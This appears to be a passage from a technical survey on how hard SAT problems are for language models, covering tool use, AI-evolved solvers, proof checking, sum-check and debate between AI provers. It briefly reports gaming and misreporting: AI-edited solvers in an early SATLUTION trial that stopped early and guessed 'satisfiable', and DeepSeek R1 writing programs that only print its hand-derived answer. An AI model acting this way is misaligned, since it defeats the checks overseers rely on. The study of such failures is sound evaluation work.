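Renaming a formula's variables and shuffling its clauses does not change the length of its shortest refutation. Verma made 15 relabelled versions of each of five pigeonhole formulas this way. Llama 3.3 correctly called all five originals unsatisfiable but was right on only 6.7% of the relabelled versions, and its accuracy fell for every formula. Llama 4 was wrong on all five originals and right on 6.7% of the relabelled versions.

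Llama 3.3 may have recognised the usual way of writing pigeonhole formulas. To test this, Verma made satisfiable formulas that looked like them. Llama 3.3 wrongly called 19% of these unsatisfiable, compared with 2% of random satisfiable formulas of the same size and density. This difference is consistent with recognition, but it is far too small to explain a 93-point drop by itself, and Llama 4 hardly showed it.

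An evaluator can check any hardness result with little effort by relabelling the formulas. If accuracy changes a lot between two versions of one formula, a similar difference between two families is weak evidence about proof length.

### Tokens spent

Verma found no consistent sign that models spend more tokens on formulas that are hard for solvers. Llama 3.3 used a median of 555 tokens on expanders and 557 on ladders, and Llama 4 used fewer on expanders than on ladders.

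Nemotron 3 Ultra, a reasoning model, also used fewer tokens on expanders, with a median of 8,385 compared with 9,998 on ladders, under a limit of 16,384. On larger formulas with twice the limit, it used more on expanders (19,976 compared with 17,889 on ladders), but the difference could have been due to chance. The second test is more informative than the accuracy results because Glucose needed between 183 and 11,579 conflicts on its expanders. But it had only 24 usable answers per family, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

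Among the unsatisfiable formulas, Nemotron reasoned longest on the random ones at density 6, which were the easiest for the solver. With the smaller limit, it reached that limit on all 28 of these formulas for which it gave a verdict, and only one verdict was right. These formulas have 2.25 times as many clauses as expanders with the same number of variables, so their length may have mattered more than how much search they required.

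### Equal clause counts are not enough

In *Beyond Clause Count*, Jiang and Cai (2026) had reported a more encouraging result for proof length. They compared Tseitin families with equal numbers of clauses and found that some were substantially harder for models than others. They proposed using proof complexity, the study of how long refutations must be, to explain why models fail on unsatisfiable formulas.

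Formulas with the same number of clauses can still differ in other ways. A graph with 20 vertices of degree 3 gives 80 clauses of three literals over 30 variables. A graph with ten vertices of degree 4 also gives 80 clauses, but of four literals over 20 variables. The second formula has a third more literals, and 4 clauses per variable instead of 2.67. Verma points out that variable counts, input lengths and clause widths all varied between Jiang and Cai's families, so any of these could have caused the difference in accuracy.

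The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. The structure of a Tseitin formula affects model accuracy in both, but Verma's study, with its closer matching, found no sign that the effect corresponds to how much search a solver needs. Jiang and Cai also found that overall accuracy often hid a strong bias towards one of the two answers, as in Verma's data.

### Failing where there is nothing to search

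The opposite test is to give models problems that need almost no search. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, did this with 2-SAT, where following implications is always enough. Their main generators each build one kind of structure:

- An implication cycle leads from a literal to its negation and back, which makes the formula unsatisfiable. The parameter is where along the cycle the negation comes.
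- An equivalence formula makes each "bound" variable equal to a "free" variable or to its negation. The parameter is the ratio of free to bound variables.
- A backbone formula forces some variables to fixed values and adds clauses over the others whose literals are all positive or all negative. The main parameter is the share of forced variables.
- A bridge formula has a group of all-positive clauses, a group of all-negative clauses and one clause connecting the groups. The parameters include the relative size of the groups and the position of the connecting clause.

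Es-sebbani and colleagues tested seven open models on ten formulas per setting, each in six wordings. They scored the verdict and, for satisfiable formulas, checked the assignment. The table shows results, in per cent, for two of the strongest models.

| Formula | Qwen3-Next-80B, verdict | Qwen3-Next-80B, assignment | GPT-OSS-120B, verdict | GPT-OSS-120B, assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence, 10 clauses | 100 | 92 | 100 | 83 |
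| Equivalence, 50 clauses | 98 | 8 | 100 | 8 |
| Backbone, 100 clauses | 98 | 73 | 100 | 83 |
| Bridge, 100 clauses | 92 | 23 | 100 | 53 |
| Implication cycle, 100 clauses | 77 | – | 40 | – |

The equivalence formulas are the clearest case of a problem that is easy for a solver but hard for a model. Whatever value a solver guesses for a variable, unit propagation then sets every variable tied to it, so the solver never reaches a conflict. Both models gave a valid assignment only 8% of the time on formulas with 50 clauses.

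Simple copying errors explain part of this. A formula with 50 clauses has 25 bound variables, and a model that gets each one right 90.5% of the time will get all of them right about 8% of the time. But for ten clauses and five bound variables, the same calculation gives a success rate of 96–98% per variable. The models therefore made more errors per variable as the formula grew, which a constant rate of copying errors can't explain.

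The structural parameters had mixed effects. Models did worse on equivalence formulas with a higher ratio of free to bound variables, and on bridge formulas whose two groups were about equal in size. The position of the connecting clause made no significant difference. Across all sizes, the balance between the two chains of an implication cycle had no significant effect either, though at 75 clauses balanced cycles were harder than lopsided ones. Es-sebbani and colleagues had expected lopsided cycles to be harder because one of their chains is very long.

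### What predicts accuracy better

Whether a formula is satisfiable often affects a model's accuracy more than how hard the formula is. In *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026), Llama3-70B was right on 53% of the satisfiable formulas at the hardest levels but on only 16% of the unsatisfiable ones. It called 80% of the unsatisfiable ones satisfiable. Llama 3.3 wrongly called 88% of the 2-SAT implication cycles satisfiable, while the other six models in that study made this error on 10.5% to 34% of them. Comparisons of two formula families should therefore include satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas from each.

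Formula length is another strong predictor of model accuracy. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* reports a test on unsatisfiable formulas with densities between 3.5 and 4.0 and from 5 up to 140 variables. Accuracy fell as the number of variables rose, especially from 25 upwards. Longer prompts or longer searches could explain the fall, but density and changes in the mix of labels could not.

Adding irrelevant clauses helps to separate these two causes. Es-sebbani and colleagues added clauses over new variables unconnected to the rest of the formula. A solver can satisfy such clauses separately, but they significantly lowered the models' accuracy on all three satisfiable families. For equivalence formulas, replacing part of the core with irrelevant clauses, without changing the total number of clauses, could make the formula easier, so structure matters as well as length.

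Correcting for length can even reverse an apparent effect of difficulty. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) tracks how a model's internal state changes as it writes out its reasoning. On harder problems, the path from the first state to the last looked less direct. But models write more on harder problems, and longer paths are less direct for purely geometric reasons. After correction for length, harder problems had more direct paths in SAT, mathematics and programming. *SPARK* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that length also confounds another internal measure, because graph problems take more text to write down as they get harder.

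The number of solutions is a less reliable guide. Hazra and colleagues found that ordinary models did better on random formulas with many solutions, but on the equivalence formulas, accuracy fell as the ratio of free to bound variables rose, even though a higher ratio gives more solutions. With 20 clauses there are ten bound variables, so a ratio of 0.2 gives two free variables and four solutions, while a ratio of 1 gives ten free variables and 1,024 solutions. Many solutions help a model that guesses, but here they came with more variables and fewer links for the model to use.

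Wording affects accuracy when it obscures the clauses. Six fixed sentence patterns, about parties, doors, teams and so on, gave similar results on the 2-SAT formulas, but accuracy dropped by about 25 points when a language model rewrote each clause as a short piece of a spy, heist or detective story. Clause order also had a significant effect, though shuffling helped with the equivalence formulas. Repeating 50 clauses with new names was about as hard as adding 50 different ones, so the models rarely noticed that they had already solved half of the problem.

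### Calibrating hardness on models

Since conflict counts are a poor guide, an evaluator can measure difficulty from the models' own answers. Item response theory, which test designers developed for school and university exams, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability that model j answers question i correctly is

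P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_j − b_i))),

where θ_j is the model's ability and b_i is the question's difficulty.

Gjølbye and colleagues fitted this formula to 32 models' answers to 500 *SATBench* puzzles. GPT-4o had an ability of 0.27 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 3.64. On a puzzle with a difficulty of 1, the formula gives GPT-4o a 33% chance of being right and Gemini a 93% chance. Puzzles' difficulties had a correlation of 0.59 with their number of clauses, so the number of clauses accounts for only about a third of the variation in difficulty (0.59² = 0.35).

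Difficulty scales like this can hold for new models. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated difficulties for six benchmarks from the results of thousands of models. They then tested Qwen3 models whose results had not been used in the estimates, and accuracy fell steadily as estimated difficulty rose. Human measures of difficulty were much less reliable. The number of reasoning steps, for example, correlated with estimated difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH.

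Yes/no questions need a change to the formula, because the Rasch model assumes that a weak enough model is almost always wrong. With balanced answers, a better version is

P = 1/2 + 1/2 · 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_j − b_i))).

This matters for the *SATBench* scale, where 19 of the 32 models have abilities within 0.5 of zero. Those abilities correspond to 38–62% accuracy on a puzzle of difficulty zero, about what guessing would produce. A bias towards "satisfiable" would also make unsatisfiable puzzles look harder than they are. Asking models for evidence avoids much of this problem. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) have models write proofs that a program checks. They also use a version of the formula that lets questions differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones.

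Item response theory estimates a question's difficulty from many models' answers to it, but a generator is useful because its questions are new. The evaluator therefore has to predict the difficulty of an instance that no model has seen.

Researchers who study solvers have a method for this, called an empirical hardness model. They run a solver on thousands of instances, compute simple features of each one, and fit a regression that predicts the running time of new instances. An evaluator could do the same with model answers by replacing b_i with a weighted sum of features:

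b = w₀ + w₁ · log(variables) + w₂ · (distance from the crossover density) + w₃ · log(prompt length) + w₄ · (1 if unsatisfiable, 0 if not) + w₅ · log(1 + conflicts).

The weight w₅ measures how much search cost matters among instances that are alike in the other features. To estimate it, the evaluator needs instances in which the features vary separately, such as expanders and ladders, instances with irrelevant clauses, and instances with each answer at every size. For some models in Verma's ladder data, ranking the ladders by conflict count gave the same order as ranking them by length, so no analysis could separate the effects of the two.

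A single scale also works only if the same instances are hard for all models. Llama 3.3 did better on ladders and Llama 4 on expanders, so one difficulty value per family cannot describe both. Gjølbye and colleagues found that leaving out any one model barely changed their scale, but this only shows that no single model dominated it. A better check is to group the models, for instance by developer or by whether they reason at length, and fit a scale to each group. If these scales rank the instances differently, each group needs its own.

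## Models that can run code or call a solver

GPT-5 finished about a fifth of its runs on 50-variable formulas when it had to work in text. A conventional solver solves a random formula of that size in a fraction of a second. A model that can call a solver only has to copy the clauses into a program, run it and report the result.

Tools raise the size of random 3-SAT problems a model can solve from a few dozen variables to around 600, where solvers start to take hours. The test then measures the solver, so an evaluator who wants to learn about the model has to give it work the solver can't do, such as turning a description into variables and constraints, choosing a method, and noticing when a run has gone wrong.

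### MathConstraint

Pati, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MathConstraint*, tested 12 models on the same problems with and without tools. Their generator covers 39 types of problem with adjustable parameters, including graph colouring, Latin squares, placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, and building graphs with given properties. The model must give a solution or report that none exists. The benchmark is built in three steps:

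1. The generator picks a problem type and parameters, and writes both an English prompt and an encoding for a solver.
2. A reference solver gets up to an hour to find the answer. The generator drops any instance that the solver does not finish.
3. A group of six frontier models attempts the instance, which enters the benchmark only if at least one of them fails.

When models improve, the evaluator can repeat the process with harder parameters. To check a solution, a program adds it to the encoding as fixed values and runs the solver again, so any valid solution is accepted. A model that answers "impossible" doesn't have to give a proof, only match the solver's answer.

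The easy set has 266 instances of 25 types, and the hard set has 329 instances covering all 39 types. In the tool condition, models could run Python with several solvers installed, with a limit of 60 seconds per call and eight rounds of calls. The table gives the results in per cent. "Verdict" counts every correct answer about whether a solution exists, even if the model's solution is invalid. The last column counts only the answers that models reached within four rounds.

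| Model | Easy set, no tools | Hard set, no tools | Hard set, no tools, verdict | Hard set, tools | Hard set, tools, within four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.6 | 66.9 | 79.0 | 80.9 | 63.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3 | 42.6 | 56.8 | 77.5 | 59.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.2 | 18.5 | 72.0 | 70.5 | 33.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.2 | 51.7 | 67.2 | 72.9 | 50.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72.6 | 24.9 | 76.3 | 62.3 | 28.0 |
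| Grok 4.20 | 85.0 | 58.1 | 67.8 | 66.6 | 45.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 82.7 | 39.5 | 49.2 | 41.3 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74.4 | 34.0 | 61.4 | 36.5 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 81.2 | 47.4 | 72.3 | 66.3 | 41.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 77.1 | 35.9 | 42.9 | 59.9 | 28.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 69.2 | 39.5 | 47.7 | 36.5 | 31.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.9 | 8.5 | 62.9 | 31.9 | 31.9 |

The first six models were used to filter the instances. Without tools, they scored 72.6–87.6% on the easy set and 18.5–66.9% on the hard set.

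Harder parameters explain only part of this fall. Problems that require producing a graph with given properties are much easier for the models than the rest, and they make up 59% of the easy set but only 31% of the hard set. If the hard set had the same mix as the easy one, GPT-5.5 would have scored about 77% on it, so nearly half of its 21-point fall comes from the change in mix. That change accounts for only about 5 points of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 57-point fall.

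The filter also lowers the scores. If six models each solve 90% of the candidate instances and their failures are unrelated, the filter discards the 53% of candidates that all six solve. Each model then scores only 79% on the remaining 47%. A seventh model that also solves 90% of the candidates, and whose failures are unrelated to the others', would still score 90% on the filtered set and look much better than the other six, although it is no more capable. Real models tend to fail on the same instances, which makes this advantage smaller. Pati and colleagues acknowledge that the filter ties the benchmark to the models used to build it. An evaluator who wants to compare new models with old ones should also report scores on the unfiltered candidates.

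Within the hard set, the reference solver's running time barely predicted which instances models would get wrong. The correlation between the logarithm of running time and accuracy was −0.15 without tools and −0.14 with them.

### What the tools added

Tools raised the average score of the six frontier models by 28 points, from 44% to 72%. Sonnet gained the most, 52 points. Across all 12 models the average gain was 20 points, and GPT-OSS-120B did slightly worse with tools.

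Some of these gains have little to do with search. With tools, Llama 3.3's score rose from 8.5% to 31.9%, but it solved only 4% of the solvable problems and was right on 96% of the unsolvable ones. Answering "impossible" every time would have scored 30.7%.

Without tools, Claude Opus 4.7 hit its output limit on 128 problems, more than two-thirds of its failures. With tools, it hit the limit on only four, so part of its 35-point gain may come from needing less text. The models also ran with different settings. Sonnet had no budget for extended reasoning, while GPT-5.5 ran at high effort, so the table compares configurations as much as models.

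Models did not always use a solver when they had access to one. About 60% of Sonnet's Python calls and 47% of GPT-5.5's were plain loops that tried possibilities one by one.

### Right verdicts without valid solutions

Pati and colleagues define the witness gap as the difference between a model's verdict score and its full score. Without tools, the gap was 53.5 points for Sonnet and 12.2 for GPT-5.5. They conclude that deciding whether a solution exists is easier than constructing one.

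Sonnet's results are weak evidence for this. A solution exists for 69.3% of the problems, so always answering "solvable" would give a verdict score close to Sonnet's 72%. Sonnet was right on only 17% of the unsolvable problems. It mostly answered "solvable" regardless of the problem, and then gave an invalid solution.

GPT-5.5's gap is smaller but more informative. It gave the right verdict on about 80% of the solvable problems and 77% of the unsolvable ones, so it could tell the two apart. But on 40 solvable problems, it gave an invalid solution along with the right verdict.

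With tools, Sonnet's gap shrank to 21 points, while GPT-5.5's stayed at about 13. Of GPT-5.5's 63 remaining failures, 44 were invalid solutions. A working solver returns only solutions that satisfy the constraints it is given, so these failures suggest the model encoded the problem wrongly, miscopied the result or guessed.

### Tool budgets

Pati and colleagues replayed the records of runs with a tool budget of eight rounds and counted only the answers that came within four. Sonnet's score fell 37 points by this count, the largest drop among the models. The researchers did not run the models again with a four-round budget, so the drop may differ from the effect of actually halving it.

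The replay shows when the models finished, which may be later than they needed to, because no model knew how many rounds it had. GPT-5.5 scored 63.2% in the four-round replay but 66.9% without tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 also scored lower in the replay than without tools. A model that knew it had only four rounds could at least have answered without tools, so Pati and colleagues describe the replay as a lower bound. To measure the real effect of a budget, an evaluator has to tell the model the budget and run it again.

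The way a test collects answers can also change the ranking. In 88 of its 329 runs with tools, GPT-5.5 never called the function for submitting an answer. The program then looked for an answer in the model's last message, and 67 of these answers were right. If those 67 had counted as wrong, GPT-5.5 would have dropped from first place to third.

### When translating loses to solving directly

*A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using a model. The model either acts as a solver and writes the answer itself, or acts as a formalizer and writes a program that computes the answer. The program is written in Python or for the Z3 solver, which handles arithmetic as well as logic.

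They tested six models on 100 problems from each of four families: scheduling a meeting, planning a trip, planning a day of meetings in different places, and solving logic grid puzzles from *ZebraLogic*. If a program crashed or found no solution, the model could revise it up to five times. Even so, formalizing the problems scored lower than solving them directly in 12 of 16 comparisons for reasoning models and in 4 of 8 for the others.

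Formalizing should cope better with large problems, because a problem's description grows much more slowly than the number of possible answers. But in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and problem family that Amonkar and colleagues examined, accuracy on the fifth of problems with the most constraints was less than half the accuracy on the fifth with the fewest.

Small translation errors can produce such a decline. If a model encodes each constraint correctly 98% of the time, it gets all of them right in 82% of problems with ten constraints but only 45% of problems with 40. Amonkar and colleagues examined faulty programs by hand and found that most of the errors were wrongly defined constraints. One program set a meeting time to 9:16 instead of 9:18. The solver can't detect such a mistake, because the program runs normally and returns a valid answer to a different problem.

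The models also did not always formalize the problem when asked to. Fewer than half of DeepSeek R1's reasoning traces were mainly about the code. In many of the others, R1 first tried to solve the problem by hand, and sometimes it then wrote a program that only printed its answer. An overseer can check nothing in such a program except the answer.

These results are compatible with the large gains on *MathConstraint*. Its problems often have a short description and a huge number of candidate solutions, so a program saves a lot of work. The scheduling problems have many small details, but a reasoning model can often manage the search alone. The rules also differed, because models on *MathConstraint* could test pieces of code, look at the output and still answer in their own words, while Amonkar and colleagues' formalizers had to let the program produce the answer.

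### AI systems that rewrite SAT solvers

AI systems are also improving the solvers that evaluators use to measure hardness. In an early example, *AutoSAT*, language models rewrote a solver's heuristics, the rules that guide its choices. The modified solver beat MiniSat on 12 of 19 sets of formulas, and the much stronger solver Kissat on four.

*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) extended this to whole solvers with tens of thousands of lines of code. Its system, SATLUTION, started with five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition, the field's annual contest. In each of about 70 cycles, one model planned a change and another edited the code. A program then checked the new solver's satisfying assignments and refutations, and timed the solver on 400 competition formulas.

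The checks were necessary because, in an early trial of 20 cycles without fixed rules, seven solvers failed and eight became much slower. Some changes made the solver stop early and predict that a formula was satisfiable.

The system's best solver solved 347 of the 2025 competition's formulas, none of which the system had used, compared with 334 for that year's winner, AE-Kissat-MAB. Yu and colleagues describe the 2025 winners as human-designed, but Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) say in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* that AE-Kissat-MAB's developers used a language model to optimise it. That solver's advantage was in finding solutions. It solved 173 satisfiable formulas, ten more than the runner-up, according to official SAT Competition results.

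The 2026 competition added a track for AI-tuned solvers, which had to beat the best solver made without AI to win a prize. A team led by Huawei won the satisfiable-formula group in the parallel version of this track, according to 机器之心's *LLM For Algorithm Design，华为联合团队斩获SAT 2026大赛AI赛道冠军* (2026). In the main track, where each solver has 5,000 seconds per formula, the winner solved 276 formulas, according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026).

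Green and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write a separate solver for each of 189 families of formulas. A run took about an hour and a half and cost $37 on average. They tested each solver on formulas that the model had not seen and compared it with whichever of four recent competition winners did best on that family. The model's solvers were 12 times as fast on average, or five times as fast when the time to check their answers was included.

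Many of the specialist solvers identified the original problem that the clauses encoded. One detected that its formulas were about placing rooks on a chessboard, and proved them unsatisfiable by counting rows. On a family of parity formulas, the specialist was more than 300,000 times as fast as the general solver. But specialists can be fragile. On one colouring family, the specialist's score was 10,000 times worse than the general solver's because of a formula with renamed variables and reordered clauses. The training formulas had included none like it.

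This affects any difficulty scale based on conflict counts or running times. An instance with a hidden pattern, such as a pigeonhole or Tseitin formula, may stop being hard once someone spends $37 on a solver for it. A model with code access and enough time could write that solver during the test. Random formulas at the crossover have no such pattern, so their difficulty should be more stable. At the growth rate Xu and colleagues measured, even a new solver that was five times as fast on these formulas could handle only about 50 more variables in the same time. The October 2026 algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis don't change these measurements, because they are slower at every practical size.

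An evaluator should record the name and version of the solver used for each difficulty score and keep the instances, so that others can measure their difficulty again with newer solvers.

### Which condition to use

A test without tools measures how long a model can keep track of a search in its own text. A reasoning limit fitted to the results can greatly underestimate what the same model will solve when users let it run code.

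Testing a model with tools shows whether it can state a problem correctly and manage a search. Clause density is a poor difficulty setting here because the solver handles most of the difficulty it creates. The number and variety of constraints in the description are better settings.

A third condition, in which the model gets the solver and a correct encoding of the problem, helps to explain failures. If the model succeeds with the encoding but fails without it, translating the problem into an encoding was the obstacle. If it fails in both cases, the likely causes are its handling of the tools or the difficulty of the search.

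When a model uses tools, an overseer also has to check that the formula the model wrote matches the problem the user described. If it doesn't, a refutation can be valid for the formula and still prove nothing about the problem.

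## What it costs to check an answer

Once an overseer knows that a formula matches the problem, the work needed to check an answer depends on the claim being made. The table compares four claims about a random 3-SAT formula with 300 variables and 1,280 clauses, close to the hardness peak. The prover is whoever gives the answer and has to defend it, such as an AI model.

| Claim | What the overseer receives | What the overseer does |
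|---|---|---|
| This assignment works | 300 true/false values | looks up at most 3,840 literals |
| No assignment works | a refutation, whose length grows exponentially with the number of variables | checks every step |
| Exactly K assignments work | 300 polynomials with at most 4,140 coefficients in total | does about 20,000 additions and multiplications of 91-digit numbers |
| This player can force a win | the record of one game between two provers | looks up at most 3,840 literals |

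The last two checks are cheap for the overseer, but they make heavy demands on the provers.

### Proofs that no assignment works

A solver can record its reasoning as it searches, usually in the DRAT format, which Heule (2016) defines in *The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker*. Each line of a DRAT proof adds a clause to the formula or deletes one. The proof succeeds when it adds the empty clause.

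The checker tests most added clauses by reverse unit propagation. It assumes that every literal in the new clause is false, then uses unit propagation to work out what follows. If this leads to a conflict, the existing clauses imply the new one.

The six-clause formula that took five resolution steps to refute needs only two steps here. Its clauses are:

1. (x1 ∨ ¬x2)
2. (x2 ∨ x3)
3. (x2 ∨ ¬x4)
4. (¬x1 ∨ ¬x3 ∨ x4)
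5. (x1 ∨ x2)
6. (¬x1 ∨ ¬x2)

| Clause added | How the checker confirms it |
|---|---|
| 7: (x1) | Assume x1 is false. Clause 1 makes x2 false, and clause 5 then fails. |
| 8: the empty clause | Clause 7 makes x1 true, clause 6 makes x2 false, clause 2 makes x3 true and clause 3 makes x4 false. Clause 4 then fails. |

A DRAT checker must find these chains of clauses itself. A newer format, LRAT, lists them as hints: 1, 5 for the first step and 7, 6, 2, 3, 4 for the second. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) notes that a checker with these hints does no searching, so it is small enough for researchers to prove it correct. A fast but untrusted program can convert DRAT into LRAT. According to *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016), the converter might even turn an incorrect proof into a correct one, which is harmless because the trusted checker examines only the converted proof.

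DRAT also allows some clauses that do not follow from the formula, as long as adding them never makes a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. The checker merges the new clause with every existing clause that contains the opposite of the new clause's first literal, and each result must pass the propagation test. If they all pass, any assignment that satisfies the old formula but not the new clause can be changed to satisfy both by making that first literal true. This rule lets a proof use symmetry, for example by fixing the colour of one vertex when the colours are interchangeable.

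### How large the proofs get

In *Heuristic average-case analysis of the backtrack resolution of random 3-Satisfiability instances*, Cocco and Monasson measured the size of the search trees that a DPLL solver builds when it refutes random formulas. The number of nodes grows as 2^(ωn), where n is the number of variables and ω depends on the clause density.

| Clauses per variable | ω | Extra variables that double the tree |
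|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 0.089 | 11 |
| 7 | 0.0477 | 21 |
| 10 | 0.0320 | 31 |
| 20 | 0.0153 | 65 |

One formula with 120 variables and a density of 4.3 produced a tree of 7,597 nodes. At the measured growth rate, a similar formula with 300 variables would produce a tree of about 500 million nodes. A 300-variable formula with a density of 10 produced only 6,610 nodes. Clause-learning solvers do better near the threshold, but the lower bounds for resolution also apply to them.

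The best-known giant proof is about Pythagorean triples, whole numbers with a² + b² = c². In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) showed that the numbers from 1 to n can be split into two groups with no such triple in either group if n is at most 7,824, but not if n is 7,825 or more.

Their formula has a variable for each number and two clauses for each triple. One clause prevents all three numbers from being in the first group, and the other does the same for the second. After simplification, the formula for 7,825 had 3,745 variables and 14,672 clauses. The researchers split it into a million cases and solved them on 800 processor cores in about two days.

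A computer can check the split for 7,824 in a second. The proof that none exists for 7,825 takes up almost 200 terabytes, or 14 terabytes when compressed. The researchers therefore published a 68-gigabyte file that specifies how a solver should divide the cases, so that others can regenerate the proof. Regenerating it takes about 13,000 hours of processor time, and checking it takes another 16,000.

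Later work used checkers that had been proved correct. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports a new check of the Pythagorean proof. In *Schur Number Five*, Heule (2017) solved a related problem about colouring whole numbers. The table gives processor time in years.

| Proof | Solving | Checking | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagorean triples, 2016 | 4.0 | 1.8 | almost 200 terabytes |
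| Pythagorean triples, solved again from the published cases | 1.4 | 7.1, plus 2.4 to add hints | 389 terabytes with hints |
| Schur Number Five | 14 | 36 | over 2 petabytes |

In the last two cases, checking the proof took longer than finding it, so a refutation does not necessarily save an overseer computation. It does let the overseer trust a small checker instead of a complicated solver. The overseer must also trust the translation into clauses, which took 19 lines of code for the Pythagorean problem.

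Storage is easier to avoid. In *Happy Ending* (2024), a proof about points in the plane, the solver sent each step straight to a verified checker, so nobody had to store the whole proof. Checking proofs this way also helps when old files disappear. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (2026) found that the link to the 68-gigabyte Pythagorean file was dead by August 2026. Its tool checks proofs as the solver produces them, so repeating a result requires solving the problem again but not storing terabytes.

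### Checking a count with random questions

No short proof is known for the claim that a formula has exactly K satisfying assignments. The sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992, instead lets an overseer check the claim by asking the prover random questions, with a tiny chance of being fooled.

The formula (x1 ∨ x2) ∧ (¬x1 ∨ x3) has four satisfying assignments. To check this, write true as 1 and false as 0. A clause fails only if all its literals are 0, so it becomes 1 minus the product of (1 − literal) over its literals. Multiplying the clauses gives

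g(x1, x2, x3) = [1 − (1 − x1)(1 − x2)] · [1 − x1(1 − x3)].

This polynomial is 1 for satisfying assignments and 0 for the others, so its sum over all eight assignments is the number of satisfying ones, 4. The protocol also uses the polynomial's values when the variables are other numbers, such as 3 or 5. All arithmetic is modulo a prime, here 101.

1. The prover replaces x1 with T, sums g over both values of x2 and x3, and sends g₁(T) = 2 + T − T². The overseer checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 2 + 2 = 4, picks the random number 3 and computes g₁(3) = −4.
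2. With x1 = 3, the prover sends g₂(T) = −3 + 2T. The overseer checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = −3 − 1 = −4, picks 5 and computes g₂(5) = 7.
3. With x2 = 5, the prover sends g₃(T) = 14 − 21T. The overseer checks that g₃(0) + g₃(1) = 14 − 7 = 7, picks 4 and computes g₃(4) = −70.
4. The overseer puts 3, 5 and 4 into g directly and gets (−7) · 10 = −70. The values match, so the overseer accepts.

If the prover had claimed five solutions, it would have needed a first polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, such as 2 + 2T − T². This differs from the true first polynomial by T, so the two agree only at T = 0. If the overseer picks any other number, the prover has to defend a new false claim in the next round. The last step compares the final claim with the real polynomial. The prover must not be able to predict the overseer's numbers, or it could choose a false polynomial that agrees with the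 true one at the number the overseer will pick.

Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. The degree in each variable is the number of clauses that contain it. Here the degrees are 2, 1 and 1, so a cheating prover succeeds with probability at most 4/101. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #3SAT* (Goenka and Jhanwar, 2026) gives the general bound as 3m/p for a 3-SAT formula with m clauses and a prime p. The prime must be larger than 2^n so that different counts stay different modulo p. For the formula with 300 variables, the chance of error is then below 10⁻⁸⁶.

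Setting K = 0 turns this into a check that no assignment works. The overseer then needs about 160 kilobytes of messages instead of a long refutation. But the standard honest prover sums over all assignments, which is feasible for 30 variables but not for 300, and is much more work than writing a refutation.

Goenka and Jhanwar's November 2026 paper reduces the prover's work in theory. The algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis can count satisfying assignments, but a sum-check prover also needs sums of g when some variables have values other than 0 and 1. They observed that each factor in such a sum still depends on at most three variables, as the algorithms require. The prover can therefore compute its messages with at most n + 3m runs of a counting algorithm, plus one run for the initial count.

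For sparse formulas, which have at most a fixed number of clauses per variable, this takes time 2^O(n/√log n), multiplied by a polynomial. The overseer's work and the error bound stay the same. The paper does not show a practical speedup at realistic sizes.

The result does not extend to dense formulas, because the counting algorithms first replace them with sparser ones, which changes the polynomial g that the overseer is checking. Even writing every clause twice changes g to g², although the satisfying assignments stay the same.

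### Debate between two provers

Now let two players take turns setting the variables of the 300-variable formula. The first player wants the formula to be true and the second wants it to be false. A full winning strategy for the first player must include a reply to every sequence of moves by the second, and there are 2¹⁵⁰ such sequences.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge. Here, Alice plays first, Bob plays second, and the judge checks who won. Alice has a winning strategy if the first player can force a win, and otherwise Bob has one. A single game therefore shows whether the first player can force a win, as long as the player with the winning strategy plays correctly.

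The same reasoning applies to a much larger class of problems. Suppose the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm H that takes a question q and the debaters' statements as input.

| Statements | The claim is true if | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| none | H(q) accepts | P |
| one, by Alice | ∃x H(q, x) accepts | NP |
| two, by Alice then Bob | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) accepts | Σ₂P |
| polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) accepts | PSPACE |

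PSPACE contains every problem that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. By a standard theorem, any such problem can be written in the form of the last row, so a debate with perfect play can decide it.

Counting solutions is also in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues use prime numbers as their example, but the method works for formulas too. If Alice claims that the three-variable formula above has five solutions, she has to say how many have x1 false and how many have x1 true. Suppose she says three and two. Bob knows that only two have x1 false, so he challenges the first number. Alice then splits that number by the value of x2, and they continue until she makes a false claim about a single assignment, which the judge can check. This needs no algebra, unlike sum-check, but it needs an opponent who can count the solutions.

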